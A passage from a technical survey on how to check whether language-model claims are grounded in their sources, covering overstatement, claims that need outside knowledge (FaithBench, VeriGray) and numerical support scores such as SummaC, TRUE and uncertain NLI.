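The word "only" can have the same effect. "Only adults with mild asthma took the drug daily" does not entail "Only adults with mild asthma took the drug", since others may have taken it weekly. Deleting a word can also make a general statement stronger. "Electric cars are quiet" does not entail "Cars are quiet", although "She drives an electric car" does entail "She drives a car".

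A claim can also mislead by being weaker than its source, and a check that looks only for excess strength will miss this. If every patient finished the trial and a model writes that some did, the source entails the claim, but readers will conclude that others dropped out. "Patients on the drug may have had fewer attacks" casts doubt on a result that the asthma report states plainly. The judge prompt in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* permits less certain wording, so it would allow this sentence. Annotators applying the "according to" test would have grounds to reject it, because their instructions tell them to fail misleading wording.

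### TriQua's error categories

A splitter can strengthen a claim before any judge checks it. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) presents a system designed to prevent this. The system turns text into triples of subject, relation and object, and attaches qualifiers for details such as time, place or condition. It keeps words like "may" inside the relation, so the hedged sentence about severe asthma would become (the drug, may help, people with severe asthma).

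To test the splitting of text into facts, two judge models compared each extracted fact with the text it came from. Three of their four error categories cover facts stated more strongly than in the text, and the fourth covers invented information.

| Category | Text | Faulty extracted fact |
|---|---|---|
| Condition error | The software update could potentially fix the bug. | The software update fixes the bug. |
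| False exclusivity | A water molecule is composed of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. | A water molecule is composed of two hydrogen atoms. |
| Precision error | Most restaurants are closed on Sundays. | Restaurants are closed on Sundays. |

A claim is falsely exclusive when it implies "only" without support from the source. For example, "composed of" implies a complete list, so readers will take a partial list after it to be the whole. "The car features GPS" is a fair extract from a longer list of features, because "features" does not imply that the list is complete.

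The judges' instructions allow a claim to omit a fact's date or place, so "Alice played for Team B in 2008" entails "Alice played for Team B". This is safe for a single past event, but it can be a serious error in a general statement, as when "Restaurants are closed on Sundays" becomes "Restaurants are closed". The instructions allow the omission only if the core assertion stays the same, so the judge has to notice when it changes.

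On 200 long answers by GPT-4, the judges found that the text entailed about 98% of TriQua's facts. The figure was 96% to 97% for VeriScore, which extracts whole sentences, and 91% to 93% for RefChecker, which extracts triples without qualifiers. A bare triple has no natural place for a condition, which may explain some of the gap. On 157 shorter biographies, all three systems scored above 99%. These rates combine all four categories, so they cannot be used to tell how many errors were overstatements.

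Liu and colleagues also used TriQua to check claims against evidence in CLEARFACTS, a collection of fact-checking datasets. With all five models they tried, judging each claim whole gave an F1 0.3 to 4.1 points higher than using TriQua. They then examined 50 claims that TriQua had rejected but that were labelled as supported in the dataset and judged supported when taken whole. In 23 cases the claim was flawed, for example because it overclaimed, had the wrong scope or contained an unsupported modifier. In 20, TriQua was wrong or too strict.

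So part of TriQua's apparent disadvantage came from catching faults that the annotators and the other judge had missed. However, the researchers classified their own system's disagreements, and the sample contained no claims that TriQua had wrongly accepted.

TriQua's score gives partial credit, counting each triple and each qualifier as one unit. A statement with the right population for France but the wrong year would get credit for the population. Claim 4 would get none, because it forms a single triple whose relation is too strong. On the biographies, this scoring came closer to human scores than marking each fact right or wrong, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 to 0.10.

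### Overgeneralisation in summaries of research

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often ten models broaden scientific findings when summarizing them. The models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and of 100 full medical articles.

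They looked for three changes. The first turns a quantified finding into a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no "some" or "most", such as "parental warmth is protective". The second puts a past-tense result into the present tense. The third turns a description into a recommendation, as when the finding that patients benefited from a therapy becomes advice to use it.

The six newer models were tested in March 2025 on 100 medical abstracts. The table gives the share of abstracts for which each model introduced a broader conclusion that the abstract lacked.

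| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

The opposite change, from a broad conclusion to a narrow one, occurred in at most 5% of these summaries, so the errors were far from random. Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common for every model in the table that the researchers tested with and without that request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the whole study, the request nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut those odds by 76%.

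Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which covers new medical research. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. This odds ratio is larger than the ratio of frequencies. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would, which is less than three times the experts' share.

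The coding also treated mild and serious changes alike, so the rates measure how often the summaries broadened a finding but not how badly. In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, the source says that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats, and the summary says that it "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would accept that change. In another, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes, and ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list both as changes of tense, but the second also turns an association into a cause. The study did not assess whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions, since its standard was faithfulness to the text.

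How much a generic statement overstates a result depends on how people read it. "Children like sweets" can mean that some, most or all children do. TriQua's precision rule treats "Restaurants are closed on Sundays" as universal, although many people would say this even if they knew of exceptions.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate, among other things, how widely 18 findings from psychology and medicine applied, from only the people studied to everyone. The findings were worded as generics, in the past tense or with a hedge. Laypeople took the generics to apply more broadly than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave higher ratings still. A reader may therefore take a generic as a sweeping claim when the scientist meant it narrowly. A judge model might misread a generic in the source in the same way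 and accept a universal claim that the scientist never intended, though the study did not test models as judges.

### Newer models and longer reports

Research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations, create a harder version of the problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a conclusion "smoothed" if it draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

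Their method extracts a report's main conclusions, and two model-based agents then search the documents the report cites. One looks for support and the other for limits, conditions and counterevidence. A judge uses both sets of evidence, grouped by topic, to score each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. These are the results on the largest of their four datasets, with 404 to 445 conclusions per system.

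| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

These rates are not comparable with those of Peters and Chin-Yee, because the task and the standard differ. They show that overstatement is still common in newer models and that its rate varies greatly between systems. Reading more of the sources may help, but it cannot explain all of the differences, because Luna had one of the lowest rates although it opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

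A yes-no check can easily miss smoothing. One report concluded that a particular way of generating images looked more promising than a design built around the image generator Stable Diffusion. It cited a paper which reported that a model using this method had beaten a version of Stable Diffusion in human ratings. But a table in the same paper gave that model a lower score on another test. A check that retrieved only the human ratings would find support for the conclusion and miss the lower score.

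Even within one paper, the label may depend on which passage the claim is checked against. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion, so a claim that matches the abstract can be stronger than the discussion supports. If the full article is available, a checker should look for qualifications throughout it before accepting a strong claim.

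### Fabricated or partly supported

Two schemes described earlier would score claim 4 differently, one as an error and the other as a success. The judge prompt in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* puts sentences that are stronger or more certain than the document in "Fabricated", along with outright inventions. The prompt used by Lin and colleagues labels an overstated claim "partially supported", and they counted partial support as support when they reported how often citations supported their claims.

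Their automatic judge was also more lenient than people. It agreed with a human check on 20 of 24 pairs of claims and citations, and in the other four it found support where the human did not.

Claim 4 could be labeled "Fabricated" because the source does not entail it. The missing word, "mild", may also be the one that matters most to the reader. The trial enrolled only people with mild asthma, so a patient with severe asthma who reads claim 4 will learn of a benefit that the trial did not measure in patients like them. "Partially supported" also has no obvious lower limit. Even "The drug cures asthma" could qualify, because the source supports the weaker claim that patients on the drug had fewer attacks.

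However, "fabricated" is a poor description of a sentence that the source would support if the word "may" were added. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* reports that 12% of the summary sentences in its dataset were fabricated, but that figure does not separate sentences that needed a hedge from those that needed deleting. Under a strict reading of the rule, "Patients on the drug have fewer attacks than patients on placebo" would also count as a fabrication, only because its tense differs from the source's. From the label "partially supported", an editor can at least tell that the source contains something relevant.

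A separate label, "overstated", would avoid both problems, as long as the judge also records the strongest version of the claim that the source entails. For claim 4, that version is "The authors say the drug may help people with severe asthma". It gives an editor the correction and shows a reader how far the model went beyond its source. If a scheme has no room for another label, absence is the safer choice, because partial support can too easily be counted as support.

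## Support that needs outside knowledge

Claim 3, that the asthma trial took place in England, follows from the source only if the reader also knows that Leeds is in England. Most British readers will supply this fact without noticing. A reader who has never heard of Leeds has to look it up, and may find that there is also a Leeds in Alabama. The two readers may well choose different labels for the same claim and source.

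### What a reader may have to add

A check that banned all outside knowledge would reject almost every output. In Rashkin and colleagues' George Harrison example, the source gives the release date of "his" first solo album, and the reader has to infer that "his" means Harrison's. That inference relies on knowing that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums.

The knowledge a reader adds can be of several kinds:

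| Kind of knowledge | Claim about the asthma trial | What the reader adds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The trial enrolled people with mild asthma. | Adults are people |
| Common sense | The hospital employs doctors. | Hospitals employ doctors |
| Specialist knowledge | The patients had a chronic inflammatory disease. | Asthma is a chronic inflammatory disease |
| A fact looked up | The trial took place in a city of more than half a million people. | The population of Leeds |

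Claim 3 could belong in the second row or the fourth, depending on the reader. A doctor might say that it needs no outside knowledge, because being a chronic inflammatory disease is part of what "asthma" means. The other boundaries between rows are not much clearer.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* draws its line after the first row, but it can be hard to tell which side a particular fact belongs on. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) list "H₂O stands for water" among the facts that a document may leave out and an annotator may not know. It could equally count as the meaning of a symbol, in which case nothing is missing from the document.

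### Why the boundary causes disputes

Seo and colleagues looked for disputed labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. Four language models checked each claim against its document. The researchers kept examples where a model's label differed from the original human label and three other models, used as judges, found nothing wrong with its reasoning. Two researchers read each of the remaining 344 examples and classed 159 as ambiguous, 117 as mislabelled and 68 as the model's mistake.

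About a fifth of the ambiguous examples were ambiguous mainly because judging them required outside knowledge. In one, the document and the claim used different names for a football club, "United" and "the Red Devils". A model treated both as names for Manchester United and accepted the claim. An annotator who did not know the nickname might reasonably have rejected it.

These knowledge disputes make up under 2% of the 1,749 examples, but the true share is probably higher. The method could find only disputes where a model's label differed from the original, and the researchers gave each example a single main cause even when it had several.

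The generic hearer in AIS does not settle such cases, because the definition does not specify what the hearer knows. A hearer who knows that Leeds is in England would probably affirm "According to the report, the trial took place in England", but others could not. Telling annotators to assume nothing beyond the text does not help much either, because people rarely notice when they are assuming something they have known since childhood.

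Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each example and used the majority verdict. Taking the majority reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but the verdict still depends on what the members of one team know. All nine annotators worked in Hyderabad, and a team in Leeds might have voted differently on claim 3. The annotators could also set aside a source that required expert knowledge to understand. Because the agreement figures exclude the ratings they set aside, the figures are little help in measuring disagreement over specialist knowledge.

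Unlike the annotator who had not heard of the Red Devils, judge models have learned so many facts in training that they may treat an added fact as if it came from the source. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* by inserting short descriptions into accurate news summaries. For example, they added either "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city in America" to a summary that mentioned a hospital in Belfast. Neither phrase was in the article. The judges had to sort 1,336 summaries by whether they contained a true addition, a false one or none.

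GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.46 when it had only the article and the summary, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The researchers read 30 of the errors it made when reasoning step by step. In 19 of them, it judged an unfaithful summary faithful, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed the addition was part of the story. Retrieving evidence separately from the article and from a knowledge base corrected 9 of the 19, while checking the article first and then searching for whatever was missing corrected 11. The inserted phrases were similar in form, so the size of the effect may differ for additions that models write themselves.

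### FaithBench's labels for disputed cases

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark and label spans of text in model-written summaries, with two extra labels for borderline cases. A summary with no marked spans counted as consistent.

| Label | Definition | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | No hallucination | Claim 1 |
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it | Claim 3 |
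| Questionable | Not clearly a hallucination, so people may classify it differently | The trial enrolled roughly 250 adults. |
| Unwanted | Either the passage contradicts it, or it is neither supported by the passage, inferable from it nor factual | Claim 7 |

The definition of "benign" is very broad. Because it includes claims supported by logical reasoning, an annotator could apply the label to claim 2, which follows from the source by arithmetic. It also covers claim 6, that the drug is sold as a tablet, if that is true and the reader is glad to know it. If the drug is an inhaler, the same claim is unwanted. The source doesn't state the drug's form, so the label depends on facts that an annotator has to find elsewhere.

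Bao and colleagues chose hard cases because automatic detectors can already find the obvious ones. They took summaries by ten models from a public leaderboard where the company Vectara tracks how often models hallucinate in summaries. Five automatic detectors checked each summary, and a summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. The researchers kept the 115 passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, then removed unsuitable passages, which left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

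In a pilot with 30 summaries, many of the sports items required knowledge of European sports terms that the annotators did not have, so the researchers dropped such passages. This made the labels more reliable, but it also removed some of the best examples of claims that only a specialist can recognise as supported.

At least two of the 11 annotators labelled each summary, first independently and then after discussing their disagreements. To measure agreement, Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that an annotator had assigned to any part of it, ranking the labels from consistent through benign and questionable to unwanted. They report Krippendorff's alpha for three comparisons:

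| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

Agreement fell when the comparison included the "benign" label and fell further when it included "questionable". The second drop is unsurprising because annotators who use "questionable" have to predict that other people will disagree. Discussion raised agreement considerably from the first round, when alpha was sometimes as low as 0, so the published figures are a poor guide to how well independent annotators would agree. Bao and colleagues accept that agreement on the two borderline labels is low and that they need a better taxonomy.

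### VeriGray and the out-dependent label

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* replaces FaithBench's borderline labels with ones that do not depend on whether a reader would welcome the claim. VeriGray's annotators labelled each sentence of a summary by following a decision tree:

1. If the sentence contains no facts, as in "Would you like to learn more?", label it "no-fact".
2. If the document supports the sentence, label it explicitly or implicitly supported.
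3. If the document does not support it, check whether the document contradicts it, and whether the document and outside knowledge together support it. The answers lead to "contradicting", "out-dependent" or "fabricated".
4. If the sentence or document has several readings, repeat the procedure for each one. Label the sentence "ambiguous" if the results differ.

In the formal definitions, E is world knowledge and E ∪ D is that knowledge together with the document.

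- *Contradicting:* D ⊨ ¬s.
- *Out-dependent:* D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s.
- *Fabricated:* D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s.

Claim 3 is out-dependent. The paper's main example comes from an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who "became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963" and received his sixth in 1986. A summary of the article stated that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. This is correct, but readers can tell only if they know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket.

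This example is close to the boundary with implicit support. Golf writers use "the green jacket" as another name for the Masters title, much as political reporters use "the White House" for the US administration. An annotator who treated the phrase as an idiom would count its meaning as knowledge of the language and label the sentence implicitly supported.

In a clearer case, an article about the Booker Prize shortlist mentions that this is the prize's 46th year, and a summary calls it the 2014 shortlist. FaithBench's annotators all marked the summary sentence consistent, but VeriGray labels it out-dependent because the reader has to find out which year was the 46th.

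One example of the "ambiguous" label comes from an article in which Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". In the summary, this becomes "Syrian airspace", and the label depends on whose airspace "its" refers to. Most readers would probably take it to be Turkey's, so FaithBench's original label, "unwanted", also seems defensible.

The VeriGray documents come from FaithBench. The researchers discarded FaithBench's labels but kept its summaries for the documents they used, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. This gave 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students did the labelling, with one reviewing the other's work. For every out-dependent sentence, they had to cite a reliable web page. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* has gone through several versions, and the latest, from December 2025, gives these shares:

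| Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | 13% |
| Out-dependent | 9% |
| Fabricated | 12% |
| Contradicting | About 3% |
| Ambiguous | Under 1% |

In an earlier version, the first four figures were 63%, 13%, 8% and 11%. The researchers thank a reader for correcting dozens of annotation errors, and those corrections may explain the difference.

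A standard three-label check would label both the out-dependent and the fabricated sentences neutral. Here, more than two-fifths of those sentences were out-dependent, so the neutral label would have mixed many checkable facts with fabrications. The mixture also varies by model. GPT-5 contradicted the document or fabricated something in 6% of its sentences, but another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. For such a model, how a check treats outside knowledge matters more than the rate of outright errors.

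The shares may not hold for ordinary articles, since FaithBench chose difficult passages. The out-dependent labels also had less checking than most, because the researchers excluded out-dependent and ambiguous sentences when they used five language models to look for labeling errors.

### Problems with the definition

The definition of "out-dependent" requires the document and world knowledge together to entail the claim, but it does not require the document to contribute anything. "Paris is the capital of France" is out-dependent on the asthma report because world knowledge alone entails it. Claim 6 is also out-dependent if the drug really is a tablet. It takes only its subject from the source, yet it gets the same label as claim 3, which combines a fact from the source with one from an atlas.

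According to NIST, the organisers of the entailment challenges required that the text and background knowledge together entail the hypothesis, and that the knowledge not entail it alone. NIST's *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines* have the same rule. The reason given in lecture slides from the University of Washington is that some information changes with time. Without the rule, a true statement about who governs a country today would follow from any text, even one written under a previous government.

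Simply adding E ⊭ s to the VeriGray definition would exclude too much, however, if E contains every known fact. Suppose a public register lists the asthma trial and its location. The register is part of world knowledge and entails claim 3 without the source, so claim 3 would no longer be out-dependent. It would be better to apply the rule only to the particular outside facts that an annotator uses to reach the claim. If K stands for those facts, the conditions become:

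D ⊭ s, K ⊭ s, but D ∪ K ⊨ s

For claim 3, K is "Leeds is in England", which does not by itself establish where any trial took place. For claim 6, an annotator would have to cite something like the drug's packaging, which entails the claim without the source, so claim 6 fails the second condition. K should contain only facts found in a reference work. Otherwise, someone could make the claim about Paris qualify by adding the contrived premise "If the trial enrolled 240 adults, Paris is the capital of France". VeriGray's annotators already had to cite web pages, so writing down K would add little work.

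The definitions assume that the source D and outside knowledge E never contradict each other. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell and a summary s that says "water is odorless". Without the assumption, the summary would be both contradicting, because D ⊨ ¬s, and out-dependent, because E entails s but D does not.

E ∪ D would then entail every sentence, not only that one, just as an inconsistent source does. No sentence could be classed as fabricated, and any invention that the passage did not contradict would be classed as out-dependent.

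The researchers removed documents that contradicted themselves, but a consistent document can still be wrong. Some FaithBench passages are deliberate traps, made, for example, by combining facts about two people in the same profession. Any such passage left in VeriGray might well conflict with an encyclopedia.

One repair is to test for contradiction first. The annotator would then look for outside facts only if the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim, and would use only facts compatible with the source. "Water is odorless" would be labeled contradicting, and a separate note could record that the claim is true.

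The definitions also have no counterpart to "out-dependent" for claims that conflict with the source only when the reader adds a fact. If a model writes that the asthma trial took place in Scotland, the source rules this out only when the reader adds that Leeds is not in Scotland. The claim counts as fabricated under the definitions, although an editor could correct it using the source and an atlas. A matching label would require D ⊭ ¬s, K ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ K ⊨ ¬s.

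With these repairs, the labels would change as follows:

| Claim | VeriGray's definitions | Repaired definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The trial took place in England. | Out-dependent | Out-dependent, using "Leeds is in England" |
| The drug is sold as a tablet (if true). | Out-dependent | Absent from the source, but true |
| The trial took place in Scotland. | Fabricated | Contradicted with outside knowledge |
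| The trial enrolled 204 adults (if 240 is a misprint). | Both contradicting and out-dependent | Contradicting, but true |

E is just as hard to define after the repairs. In practice, it was whatever the annotators could find with Bing, so "fabricated" meant that they had searched and found no support. Another annotator might find the drug's packaging online and change the label for claim 6, even though the source and the claim stayed the same.

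### Whether summaries may contain such claims

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) do not allow responses to use any outside knowledge, even where it conflicts with the source document. Each of their 1,719 prompts contains a document and an instruction to answer only from it. They want to measure how well models stick to a text, separately from what the models learned in training. The ban also protects readers, because they can trace every statement to the source. A fact from a model's memory may be out of date or may concern a different place with the same name.

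Even this benchmark does not apply one clear rule. The instructions for two of its three judge models prohibit world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", without defining "trivial", and those for the third do not mention world knowledge. Claim 3 could therefore pass with one judge and fail with another on the same leaderboard.

Bao and colleagues take a more permissive view of added facts, arguing that users often value what models add through reasoning and factual knowledge. A reader who does not follow golf will learn more from "six Masters titles" than from "six green jackets". The judge prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) allows "reasonable inferences" from the source but not claims that go beyond it, and claim 3 falls somewhere between the two.

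Model rankings depend on which kinds of hallucination count. On the FaithBench summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted. It came seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too, because it had the most summaries whose worst hallucination was benign.

Annotators can also label faithfulness and truth separately and leave the decision to whoever uses the labels. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) introduces a dataset of long answers with both kinds of label. Qi and colleagues similarly count every addition as a hallucination but distinguish true ones from false ones. Separate labels take more work, because someone has to check facts outside the source as well as the source itself, but they avoid treating "a city of the United Kingdom" and "a city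 in America" as the same mistake.

The ban seems right for a summary of a contract or a patient's record, because readers may act as if every statement comes from the document. In a news summary, claim 3 does no harm, and rejecting it would mostly irritate people. Claims that rely on specialist knowledge or looked-up facts are riskier, since most readers cannot check them unaided. They are acceptable if the summary cites a second source for the added fact and the grounding check then includes that source.

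## Numerical scores of support

A grounding check can return a number, usually between 0 and 1, instead of a label. A score of 0.5 can mean at least four different things, even though it looks more precise than "partially supported".

### Four meanings of a score

- *Probability:* how likely the claim is to be true if the source is, written P(s | D).
- *Share supported:* the fraction of the claim's parts that the source entails.
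- *Confidence:* how sure the checker is that the source entails the claim.
- *Agreement:* the fraction of people who would call the claim supported.

All four scores are close to 1 for claim 1, which nearly repeats the source, but they differ for other claims. The figures in this table are invented but plausible.

| Claim | Probability | Share supported | Confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
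| 1: The trial enrolled 240 adults with mild asthma | 1.00 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3: The trial took place in England | 0.99 | 0 or 1, depending on the rule for outside knowledge | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5: It enrolled 240 adults and the drug's maker funded it | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 6: The drug is sold as a tablet | 0.30 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Some of the participants were women | 0.99 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

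The source confirms the enrolment half of claim 5, so the probability of the whole claim is the probability that the drug's maker paid for the trial. That probability is fairly high even though the source contains nothing about funding, because companies fund many trials of their own drugs. The checker's confidence is low because the source almost certainly does not entail the whole claim.

Agreement is the least common of the four, but a model can estimate it. *PromptNCE* (2026) includes a prompt that describes a study in which 100 raters label an NLI pair. The model then estimates the probability that a random rater would choose a given label.

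### Scores from an NLI classifier

An NLI classifier computes a raw number z for each label and converts the three numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. For entailment:

p_e = exp(z_e) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_n) + exp(z_c))

The probabilities for neutral and contradiction, p_n and p_c, have the same form. All three express confidence in a label. Researchers have used several formulas to reduce them to one score:

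| Output (p_e, p_n, p_c) | p_e | 1 − p_c | p_e − p_c | p_e / (p_e + p_c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear entailment (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Clear absence (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Conflict (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Clearer absence (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The second row might be claim 6, and the third might be claim 1 checked against two documents that give different enrolment figures. Subtracting p_c from p_e gives both a score of 0, although an editor would handle them differently. The ratio in the last column ignores p_n, so when the claim is absent, tiny differences between p_e and p_c can change the ratio greatly. Using 1 − p_c gives an absent claim nearly the same score as an entailed one.

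p_e is therefore the natural choice for grounding, and a related task provides some evidence for it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared p_e, 1 − p_c and the ratio, using ten other answers from the same model in place of a source text. This approach assumes that correct claims tend to recur across a model's answers more often than invented ones. p_e was the best of the three at separating correct claims from incorrect ones in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For whole answers, however, average scores based on 1 − p_c correlated better with accuracy on questions about science and geography.

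### SummaC, TRUE and their successors

Classifiers trained on sentence pairs do badly on long documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, dealt with this by comparing every document sentence with every summary sentence. One of their examples has four document sentences and three summary sentences, which gives these values of p_e:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
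|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the bottom row to get 0.67. The classifier gave an entailment score of 0.91 when applied to the whole document and summary at once, and did not detect that the third sentence was unsupported.

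The score of 0.67 is an average of the confidences for the three sentences. It matches the share of sentences that have support, two of three, but three doubtful sentences at 0.67 each would produce the same score.

Taking the highest value also means that one mistaken match can give an unsupported sentence a high score. The second version of SummaC counts how many document sentences fall into each of 50 score bands and learns a weight for each band. Over six datasets, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version and 69.4% for the best earlier method.

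Laban and colleagues also tested which of the classifier's three probabilities to use. With their best classifier, entailment alone scored 74.4%, contradiction alone 72.5%, neutral alone 71.2%, and all three together 74.0%. With two other classifiers, adding contradiction to entailment raised the score by a point or less. However, the benchmark counts both contradicted claims and claims missing from the source as inconsistent, so a method can't score higher by distinguishing them.

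In *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) found that SummaC's public code by default scores support as the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction (p_e − p_c), although the SummaC paper describes using p_e alone. When they ran the simpler version of SummaC, p_e scored 75.1% and p_e − p_c scored 69.0%. The gap was only 0.6 points (76.4% against 75.8%) when the classifier compared each summary sentence with the full document.

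Taking the highest value may explain why subtracting p_c does not help. Claim 7, that patients on the drug had more attacks, contradicts the second sentence of the asthma report, so p_e − p_c for that pair is close to −1. The report's other two sentences are neutral toward the claim and score about 0. The highest value is therefore about 0, the same as for the claim about the tablet, which the report does not mention.

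Neither of Glover and colleagues' results matches the published 72.1%. They attribute the difference to the published thresholds, which Laban and colleagues confirmed they had tuned on the test set.

The entailment metric in *TRUE* uses a classifier with 11 billion parameters that takes the source and the output together as input, instead of building the matrix, and its score is p_e. *TRUE* evaluates metrics by ROC AUC, the chance that a random consistent text scores higher than a random inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50%. The entailment metric averaged 81.5%, and the simpler SummaC averaged 81.4%. Averaging the scores of both with those of a method based on questions and answers raised the result to 86.0%, so the methods were making different mistakes.

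Newer pipelines often use a language model to judge support. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to split answers into claims and GPT-5.4 to label each claim as supported, partial, contradicted or unsupported.

A judge can produce a decimal too. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reads the probabilities that the model assigns to its next word at the point where it gives its verdict:

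p(YES) = q(YES) / (q(YES) + q(NO))

Here q(YES) is the total probability of all the ways of writing "yes", and q(NO) is the same for "no". If they are 0.60 and 0.20, the score is 0.75. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 would both become "yes" if only the answer were reported. Like p_e, the score is a confidence, and calculating it requires access to the model's word probabilities.

### Asking people for probabilities

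In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure P(s | D) directly. They had online workers move a slider to show how likely a hypothesis was, given its premise. The slider was more finely graded near 0% and 100%, because people care more about the difference between 0% and 1% than the difference between 50% and 51%. The workers rated 61,597 of the caption pairs that Bowman and colleagues had collected.

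The original labels hid a wide range of probabilities. For the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", these hypotheses were all neutral:

| Hypothesis | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

The average rating was 0.93 for entailments, 0.43 for neutral pairs and 0.02 for contradictions.

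These ratings measure plausibility, which is a poor test of grounding. Workers rated it 81% likely that a couple walking on a beach were holding hands, but a caption that said so would still add a detail that the source doesn't state. The details that language models invent tend to be plausible, so a check based on P(s | D) would pass many of them.

Chen and colleagues quote an older definition that takes background plausibility into account. It says that a text D supports a hypothesis s if D makes s more likely, that is, if P(s | D) > P(s). This is too weak for grounding. If researchers think a drug may help in severe asthma, it is more likely that the drug does help, so claim 4 would pass even without its "may".

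The best model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the workers' ratings, compared with 0.73 for a new set of human ratings. Some of its errors were severe, such as giving a 72% chance that a race car sitting in the pits was going fast.

*Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) raised the correlation to 0.81 by training larger language models. Two general-purpose models reached 0.63 and 0.70 with prompting alone. Such models tend to output mostly a few common numbers, such as 10% or 75%. The trained models instead assign a probability to each of several bands between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of the bands, weighted by those probabilities.

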